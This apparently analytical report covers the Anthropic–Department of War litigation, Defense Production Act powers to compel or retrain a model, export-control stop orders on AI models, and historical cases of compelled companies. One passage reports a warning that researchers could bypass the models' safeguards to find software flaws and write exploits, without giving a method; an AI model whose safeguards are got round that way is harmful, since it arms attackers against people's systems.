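Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identified the judges as Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who would later decide the whole case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

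The panel was visibly divided at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas worrying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion.

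#### Why the majority found "ample support"

Katsas, writing for the majority, gave the disputed verbs their plainest dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the definitions of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"). Neither definition requires a bad motive or concealment. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

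Because the definition was so broad, Anthropic's own account of its safety work became evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and trains it on a "constitution", a set of written principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. Anthropic's chief science officer had told the court that this training was meant to reduce misuse, but the majority took it as proof that Anthropic controls what Claude will do and can make it decline a task. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government users and the dispute over the Venezuela raid, and concluded that the department had reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed.

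The 2018 Act also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure would work. Under a similar requirement, the court in California had weighed the lack of any discussion of alternatives heavily against him. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted his choice of "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reasoning has some merit, since a department with thousands of suppliers cannot easily audit each one. But almost any total ban is simpler to run than a partial one, so if simplicity is enough to justify a total ban, the requirement limits the government very little.

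#### Why the majority saw no retaliation

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Neither court held that the First Amendment protects the refusal itself. Refusing a term is conduct, and a buyer can respond by walking away. If the Constitution protected every refusal a company explained as a matter of principle, the government could hardly insist on any term. Lin asked whether Anthropic's contracting position *alone* would have led to the measures, and so assumed that a response to the position alone would not be retaliation.

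The two courts also considered different speech. In its summary, the majority contrasts the contract term with Anthropic's support for AI regulation, which the company had voiced for years without losing its government work. Lin considered Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiation, which falls between the two. It is much easier to believe that officials punished this criticism than the company's general views on regulation. Lin also reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's posts as government acts in their own right, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

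The majority's two main findings are in some tension. The security risk it identified comes from Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude, which no contract term would have removed, but the reason it gave for the exclusion was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The best way to reconcile the findings is to treat the refusal as evidence of how Anthropic might use that ability, since a supplier that will not agree to a use on paper is perhaps more likely to build a model that resists it. That suspicion is reasonable, but the majority was willing to uphold the exclusion without evidence that Anthropic had tried to enforce its two military restrictions through training.

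#### Why notice after the fact was enough

The 2018 Act normally requires an agency to warn a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The agency can delay the warning if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Hegseth claimed urgency, and Anthropic argued that there was none.

The majority decided that any mistake had done no harm. The department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth turned down its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The majority rejected the constitutional claim on the ground that the department needed to move quickly and had given Anthropic a fair hearing afterwards.

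This is probably the weakest part of the ruling. When Hegseth announced the designation in February, he wrote that "this decision is final". An official is much less likely to change course after publicly committing to a decision than before making it, so Hegseth's refusal in June is poor evidence of what he would have done with the same arguments in February. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the 180 days the department gave itself to remove Claude, although it could have had reason to block new purchases at once while replacing existing systems slowly.

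The D.C. Circuit had been stricter five weeks earlier. On 18 August it ruled on the case of Hesai, which the government had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". As Lin described that ruling, the government had to give notice before listing a company unless it showed a particular need for urgency, and the judges would not presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. The court only sent the listing back to the department and did not cancel it. Even so, it would be odd if a company on a list of Chinese military companies had a stronger right to be heard than an American supplier with a security clearance.

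### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority about the 2018 Act and would have ruled that Anthropic's conduct did not meet its definition of a supply-chain risk. According to CCIA, her dissent deals only with this issue. She did not need to decide the free speech or due process claims, so no appellate judge has supported Anthropic on them.

Her argument starts from the other verbs on the list. Judges commonly interpret a general word by the words around it, and here "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she reasoned that it means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The legislative history also supported this reading, because it showed a concern with protecting government systems from "nefarious actors". On her reading, the supplier need not be foreign or an enemy. An American company that secretly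 altered its product would qualify, but one that openly told the department what it would not permit would not. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that the Act was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

She also objected to the consequences. Under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce an unwelcome restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. The company that replaced Anthropic would then have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself. This objection is strong because every AI developer shapes its model by training. If "manipulating" describes what all of them do, it cannot distinguish dangerous suppliers from the rest, and the choice of whom to exclude is left almost entirely to the secretary.

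The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after writing "an adversary" in the military statute, and that judges normally assume a change of wording is deliberate. A system can also fail a soldier whether or not the supplier meant any harm. But "any person" changes only who can create the risk. It does not settle what "manipulate" means, and it would be strange to leave "maliciously" in the list if motive were irrelevant. Congress may, however, have deliberately attached "maliciously" to one item and not the others.

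In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records describe different threats. He accepted that such records cannot decide a case alone, but noted that Supreme Court justices with different judicial philosophies have recently been willing to look beyond the text. CCIA argued that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. CCIA is not a neutral observer, since its members sell technology to the government and it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. But concern about the ruling extends well beyond Anthropic. Fifteen outside briefs supported the company, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and one supported the government.

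### Choosing another vendor, and going further

Nobody in either case denied that the department may switch to another vendor. Lin called it "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, and the D.C. Circuit majority upheld much more than that. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252, whose definition it considered narrower, so both rulings could be correct, at least on the statutes.

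The courts disagree about what officials may do once they have decided to stop buying. Lin thought the department could have used its normal purchasing powers to protect itself, including from the risk from subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit let the department exclude Claude from contractors' work for it and attach a national-security label. Under Katsas's reading, a company can receive that label even with the best of intentions, which makes it less of an accusation, but a customer or investor who hears that the Pentagon has declared a company a supply-chain risk is unlikely to know that.

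No court has supported the broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. A contractor can still use Claude for work unconnected with the Department of War. Trump's order to the civilian agencies also remains blocked, because the D.C. Circuit's decision concerned only the department's exclusion under the 2018 Act.

Whether an exclusion counts as retaliation therefore depends heavily on motive, which is hard to prove when officials don't state it. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from two social media posts and a memorandum that complained about its press coverage. An administration that refused to renew the contract, wrote a technical memorandum and posted nothing could probably have done the company considerable damage while leaving Lin little evidence of retaliation. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it could also have used the 2018 Act.

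### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider the case or all the court's active judges to rehear it en banc. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quoted its central argument, that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's judgment and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. The conflict with earlier D.C. Circuit rulings on notice looks more promising than the conflict with Lin's judgment, because the majority distinguished her case as involving a different statute.

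The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse predicted a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that the full court defers less to the executive than some of its panels do.

The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Clearinghouse litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, lists the California case as closed on 27 August. Bot Mutiny's mid-October account of the two rulings mentioned no government appeal from Lin's final judgment, though it cited WIRED as expecting that both rulings could face years of appeals. For now, the section 4713 designation stays in force, and Claude stays out of the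 department's systems and its contractors' work on them.

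## Can US law force a company to supply or retrain a model?

On 24 February Hegseth threatened to order Anthropic, under the Defense Production Act, to supply Claude without restrictions. He never issued the order, and both of Anthropic's lawsuits were about the government's decision to stop doing business with it, so no court has decided whether he could. The government can clearly require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders. It is less clear that it can dictate the terms on which it uses a company's model, and doubtful that it can make the company build a different one.

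### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Title I contains the Act's powers of compulsion. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished one routine power in Title I from two that governments have hardly tested.

The president can require a company to perform government contracts before anyone else's, and agencies routinely use this power when they buy defence goods, including software and IT services. Officials call such a purchase a rated order. An AI developer with a rated order would have to serve the government's requests first, and other customers would share whatever computing capacity was left.

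The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable of it. Officials could therefore use the Act to impose a contract even on a company that chose never to bid for one.

The allocation power is the broadest. It lets the president direct where goods, services and facilities go, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, described this as the kind of wording that executive branch lawyers slip into legislation unnoticed. Officials used the power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but Baker found that presidents have barely used it since.

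Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information from industry. A 2023 Biden executive order used it to require AI developers to report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump has since rescinded the order. The precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but a duty to report information is much narrower than a duty to hand over a product. Some Republicans called even the reporting rule overreach.

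The original Act also let the president requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that power expire in 1953. Officials would need another law to seize a developer's weights.

### One laboratory, three orders

A hypothetical laboratory sells access to a model over a network. Its contracts forbid domestic surveillance, and it has trained the model to decline requests to choose people to attack. The government sends it three orders under Title I.

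#### Serve the government first

The government can easily argue for priority because the Act grants this power explicitly and the laboratory already sells the service. The laboratory's best reply is the Commerce Department's rule on rated orders, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), under which a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". If officials wanted the model inside a classified network and the laboratory had never run one there, it could say it does not perform that service. But the Commerce Department can override the exception, and the laboratory has almost no case if the government only wants what every other customer gets.

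A company may also have little reason to fight a simple priority order. The rules let it turn away a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If those terms ban domestic surveillance, the army would get the model before other customers but still could not use it for that purpose.

#### Supply the same model without use restrictions

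Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably wanted the existing model without its contractual restrictions. The government would argue that it was asking for nothing new, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. It could call this a priority order on different terms and have the Commerce Department remove the exception for established terms of sale. Or it could rely on the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation power. The laboratory would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that, because it sells nobody an unrestricted model, the government is demanding a product it does not offer.

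Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. He also quoted Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". It would help the government that Anthropic gave military customers a looser usage policy than commercial ones, because this makes the restrictions look more like negotiable terms than part of what Claude is.

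The laboratory could also argue that allocation has a narrow meaning. In the 1950s it meant deciding who got scarce copper, so a court might read "conditions" as the terms of that distribution, not as a power to excuse the buyer from promises it would otherwise have to make.

The Act's own limits might also help the company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the military cannot otherwise get it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Officials would have struggled to make that finding about Claude, because Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. They could answer that the requirement protects civilians who compete with the military for goods, so it has little to do with the terms of a software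 contract. The government probably still has the slightly better case.

An order that removed a promise from the contract would gain the government less than it might expect, because the model would still refuse whatever the laboratory had trained it to refuse.

#### Retrain the model to remove its refusals

To justify this order, the government would start with the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Officials could call retraining a service and demand it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security already hold that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make.

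The government could also point to Claude Gov. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) notes that Anthropic fine-tuned that model to have fewer restrictions than the civilian one. A developer that already adapts its models for the government would find it awkward to say that it does not perform that service.

Baker read the statute more narrowly. He wrote that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and Congress did not state it clearly. The Commerce Department's rule supports him by default, because a retrained model is much easier to describe as "an item not supplied" than an unchanged model under a new contract.

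The major questions doctrine also favours the laboratory, because it leads judges to expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an ambiguous statute gives the executive a vast power. Rozenshtein noted that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It may weaken the government's case less here, because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry. But the further an order goes beyond requiring priority for existing products, the harder the government will find it to defend.

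Lee and colleagues also made an engineering argument that, because developers build safeguards in through training, removing them produces "a fundamentally different system" whose behaviour is unpredictable when the stakes are high. This is probably too strong as a general claim, since developers routinely adjust refusals by further training, and the military evidently found Claude Gov useful with fewer refusals. The argument is more persuasive for the safeguards in dispute, because nobody would know how a model trained to drop its caution about lethal force would behave until they had tested it thoroughly.

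The laboratory has the stronger case against retraining, even though the government would have a firmer legal basis than the FBI had when it used a vaguer law to try to make Apple unlock iPhones. An order to retrain would also be harder to enforce, because a judge can see whether a company has delivered a model but cannot easily tell whether its engineers did their best to retrain it.

This gives developers a reason to build their limits into the model instead of writing them into the contract. Lee and colleagues thought OpenAI had done roughly this in its Pentagon agreement, by building protections into its technical design and having its staff work alongside the government's. But the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude as a reason to consider the company a supply-chain risk. A developer that protects itself from compulsion this way therefore makes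 it easier for the government to justify excluding it.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

An order to retrain would also raise a First Amendment question that no court has settled. The government generally cannot make people express views they reject. If training decisions are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

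Anthropic would be a better plaintiff than most developers because it trains Claude on a written constitution. An order to change what it teaches Claude from that document looks much like an order to change the document itself.

On the other hand, the military wants the model as a tool. Software that sorts intelligence inside a classified network has no public audience, and an officer who reads its output is unlikely to take it for Anthropic's opinion. A court could reasonably conclude that the order mainly concerned the product's function rather than Anthropic's beliefs.

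The speech claim would probably be stronger for Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance than for its limit on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's objection to surveillance is a moral view, which fits a speech claim fairly well. His main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable, and a company that defends a safeguard as sound engineering will have some trouble also defending it as self-expression.

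### Obeying under protest

A company that ignores a DPA order risks criminal penalties. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

How well this protects the company depends on what the order requires. If the company only had to serve the government first, it can go back to serving customers in their original sequence after winning. If it had to drop its use restrictions, even a few days could matter, because restoring the contract term would not undo a search of Americans' records that officials had already run. Anthropic also could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Retraining takes longer, which gives a court more time to step in. But once the department had a retrained model on its own systems, the company could not switch it off.

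Officials may get what they want without issuing an order. "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result," Baker wrote. Rozenshtein likewise argued that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. A threat also leaves the company with no order to challenge in court. Its executives have to judge their risk of prosecution under a statute that even specialists cannot interpret with confidence. That uncertainty would help them in court, but it may frighten them into settling first.

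The threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused and was excluded instead. If similar private threats have worked on other companies, outsiders might not know.

The administration has since tried to get some of the same control through procurement. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on unless the government approves first. A presidential memorandum directs officials, so the rule presumably reaches companies through the contracts they sign. It would make withdrawal much harder for an existing supplier, but a company that has never signed such a contract could still decline to sell.

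### A ten-week renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, with gaps in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025. The Act was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026.

Congress renewed the Act for about ten weeks. According to the Congressional Record (2026), one section of a stopgap spending bill replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changed nothing else in the Act. Trump signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The president therefore kept every power that Hegseth had threatened to use in February, and the questions about AI remained open.

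A lapse in the Act would give companies only partial protection. When it expired in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could no longer issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, but could arguably still place new rated orders under rated contracts they had already awarded. Until Congress renewed the Act, a developer without a rated contract would be fairly safe, but one that already held a rated contract might not be.

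#### Bills that would change the Act

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April. It would extend the DPA to September 2031 and let the president use the Title I priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present he needs no declared emergency, but he must judge their use necessary or appropriate for national defence and make the finding about scarce materials. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

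The new condition would do little to protect an AI company. The president declares national emergencies, so an administration that wanted to use Title I could declare one first. It would have to do so publicly, and a court might ask whether the order really addressed the emergency. The condition would limit when the president may act, but it would not settle Baker's question of whether he can demand a product that a company does not make.

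Representative Sam Liccardo tried to address the Anthropic dispute directly with an amendment that would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reported that it failed by 16 votes to 25, along party lines. Even if it had passed, the government could still have tried to compel supply, because the amendment was aimed at blacklisting. Representative Gary Palmer proposed adding an extension to 2031, with no new conditions, to the House's annual defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

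#### The defence bill for 2027

Rozenshtein argued that the dispute arose because Congress had never set rules for military AI. If Congress restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons, companies would have less reason to write their own restrictions into contracts.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has started to do this in its version of the annual defence authorisation for fiscal 2027. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The draft would also forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

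These rules would bind the military rather than its suppliers, but they would change what a supplier permits by accepting an "any lawful use" clause. If Congress made AI surveillance of people in the United States unlawful, the clause would no longer cover it, and most of Amodei's objection to the clause on that subject would disappear. The government would then gain very little from a DPA order to remove Anthropic's restriction.

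The weapons rule falls further short of what Anthropic wanted. Its phrase about human judgment already appears in a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explained in *The NDAA* that the directive requires someone to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without human control. Anthropic objected to weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and some of these would apparently satisfy the rule.

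By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had not enacted either version by early December.

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law last year, mostly regulates how the Pentagon chooses and tests its models. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the department has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing them. The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. A company that accepted "any lawful use" could hope that Congress would notice a waiver, but would have no right to object to one.

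### The power to stop supply

In June 2026 the government used a different law to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified the order as an "is-informed" letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the department has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming specific customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

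According to press reports, the order came after another American company warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models.

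Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on the department's export regulations, which let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

According to Mayer Brown, several parts of this were new. The department had never before counted a model as controlled technology in its own right, separately from its weights and source code. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. He also treated use of a model over a network as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not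 an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions. Finally, he used a rule about particular countries to require a licence worldwide.

The department can reasonably answer that a model that writes working exploits would interest a foreign intelligence service. That might justify keeping the models from China and Russia, but it is a weak reason to require a licence for a Canadian law office. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's authority.

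The department, rather than a court, granted the first relief. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which was still under the requirement at the end of the month.

Retaliation for the earlier dispute may have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic, but it does not explain the whole episode. A specific security warning was behind the order, and within two weeks OpenAI was also limiting a new release at the government's request. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. Nobody had explained why its models needed an order when others did not, and the secrecy of the letter made the suspicion hard to dispel.

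In a statement quoted by WDIV (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet that standard.

For a company that wants to refuse the state, the stop order may be more dangerous than the DPA. Retraining a model under an order takes months of skilled cooperation, and the company could ask a court to block the order before finishing the work. Anthropic obeyed the June order the same evening, and the sales it lost while the models were offline would be hard to recover even if a court later found the order unlawful. Although that order did not require Anthropic to give the government anything, an administration could offer a licence in return for terms more favourable to the government, and the company might agree long before a judge decided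 whether it needed a licence.

Congress may strengthen this power through a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department lacks that authority now, though legislators sometimes pass laws merely to remove doubt. If the bill passes, a company could no longer object to an order against a hosted model on the ground that remote use is not an export. The department would still have to show that the model itself is controlled technology.

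## When have democracies compelled technology companies?

No court has ruled on an order to supply an AI model, so the best evidence of how democracies treat a reluctant company comes from older disputes over aircraft parts, steel, email and phones. In several, the company could not realistically refuse. It could nearly always challenge the order somewhere, but it often had to obey first and sometimes had to argue in secret.

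### Factories in the Second World War

Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, counted more than four dozen times during the Second World War when the US government seized a company in a labour dispute. Officials stepped in because the dispute might stop production. The companies were not generally refusing to sell to the government.

The Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, is a closer match for an AI developer that rejects the government's terms. It made vibration-proof mountings for aircraft and disagreed with the government about the price. In September 1944 the secretaries of war and the navy set the price under a wartime revenue law. According to *Executive Order 9493* (Roosevelt, 1944), Lord changed its terms of sale to get more than the official price and "wilfully refused" to supply the mountings at that price. A month after the price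 order, the president told the navy to take over and run the plant. *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Collisson* records that the company went to court to protect property the government had not yet taken.

Roosevelt also relied on a 1940 law that let him place compulsory orders with a factory and seize it if it did not fill them. A successor to that law survives as section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act. It covers articles and materials that Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, so it applies much more clearly to artillery shells than to commercial AI models.

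Roosevelt ordered the seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, after its warehouse workers went on strike in April 1944. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused to renew a union contract or obey the federal labour board. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 allowed Roosevelt to seize plants and facilities that produced things useful to the war, but the company objected that its main business had nothing to do with the war. Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that the government had recognised the company's importance by granting its requests for priority access to scarce supplies. The company had requested and received tens of thousands of these priority ratings. A government may one day make the same argument about an AI company that tells officials how much its models matter to national security.

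Soldiers carried Avery out of his office, and newspapers across the country printed the photograph. About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, and the government gave Montgomery Ward back within two weeks. But in December, after another strike, it seized the company's operations in nine cities. A trial judge ruled against the government, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Officials returned the property in October 1945, the day before the government filed its response in the Supreme Court. The Court then had the case dismissed as moot.

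Seizing the company also gave the government only limited control. During the first seizure, Avery still managed most of the company's affairs by telephone. In Mann's terms, Roosevelt had plenty of despotic power over Montgomery Ward but little infrastructural power.

### The steel mills

President Truman tried something similar during the Korean War and lost. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for 9 April 1952. Hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), ending the seizure after 55 days.

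Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power to take property must come from a statute or from the Constitution. Two statutes did allow seizures, one of them the DPA as it then stood. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either, and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had also considered allowing seizures to deal with strikes and rejected the idea. Black rejected the argument that commanding the armed forces lets a president take over private industry to keep it producing.

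The ruling protects companies less than its reputation suggests. Black considered it "beyond question" that Congress could authorise such a policy, and Justice William Douglas added that the government would have to pay for what it took. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out that Congress had already allowed the government to seize plants that failed to fill its compulsory orders. The steel companies won because Truman had bypassed Congress, and a company that had refused to sell steel to the army might well have lost.

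Jackson also set out a framework that judges still use. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, weakest when he acts against its will, and in "a zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent. Lee and colleagues thought an order to remove Claude's safeguards would raise questions under this framework. The president would be in the strongest position if the DPA covers such an order, but arguably in the weakest if it doesn't, because Congress has written detailed rules for directing industry and let the Act's requisition power lapse.

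War mattered in these cases mostly when Congress had declared it or passed laws allowing seizures. Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed earlier seizures to see whether long practice had given presidents this power. Woodrow Wilson had claimed authority from Congress for all eleven of his. Of Roosevelt's first twelve, existing laws covered three and another six came after Congress had declared war, which left only three comparable to Truman's. Waxman and Weitzman found that Truman's lawyers had copied most of their argument about presidential power from the Montgomery Ward briefs. An appeals court had been sympathetic to that argument in Montgomery Ward, when the government also had a declared war and a seizure statute. By 1952 the statute had expired, and Congress had never declared war in Korea.

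### Yahoo's secret case

The Protect America Act of 2007 let US officials direct communications companies to help with surveillance, without individual warrants, of people reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused to comply with the directives it received, arguing that they violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In November 2007 the government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret.

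The court ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyers, quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, recalled that they could not read the decision until 29 April, and then could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer that day on whether Yahoo would comply.

Yahoo asked to postpone compliance while it appealed. The government's response stayed classified for six years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo still refused to comply after its request for a delay was denied. At the minimum rate, the fines would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight.

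The court refused the delay, and Yahoo told the court in another sealed filing that it had begun complying on 12 May (Yahoo, 2014). A higher secret court upheld the directives on 22 August. Yahoo had therefore helped with the surveillance for more than three months before it learned the result of its appeal.

In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the Justice Department said the threatened fines against Yahoo were meant "to secure compliance with a lawful court order". Judges commonly fine people who disobey them, so that explanation is fair, but the government's secrecy in the case is harder to defend. Yahoo's lawyers discovered years later that the government had filed documents without their knowledge. They had also never seen a January 2008 ruling in which the same court reviewed the surveillance procedures under a very lenient standard. They could have used the ruling to argue that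 the safeguards were weaker than the government claimed.

Yahoo lost its appeal, but the higher court rejected the government's argument that the company had no right to raise its customers' constitutional claims, as the U.S. Department of Justice later acknowledged. The judges upheld the surveillance partly because of its safeguards, so a company that receives a new directive can check it against those safeguards.

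The government also used Yahoo's defeat to persuade other companies to hand over customer information. With the court's permission, officials showed them documents from the case, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over*. The public knew almost nothing about Yahoo's part in the case until Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents in 2013. The case was then slowly unsealed, and Yahoo published over 1,500 pages in 2014 and more in 2016, according to a summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo's lawyers had expected to wait 25 years before they could talk about the case.

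### Apple and the FBI

On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write new software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. A married couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December, and one of them had used the phone. The software would let the FBI try passcodes electronically, without delays and without the phone erasing itself after ten wrong guesses. Pym acted under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction.

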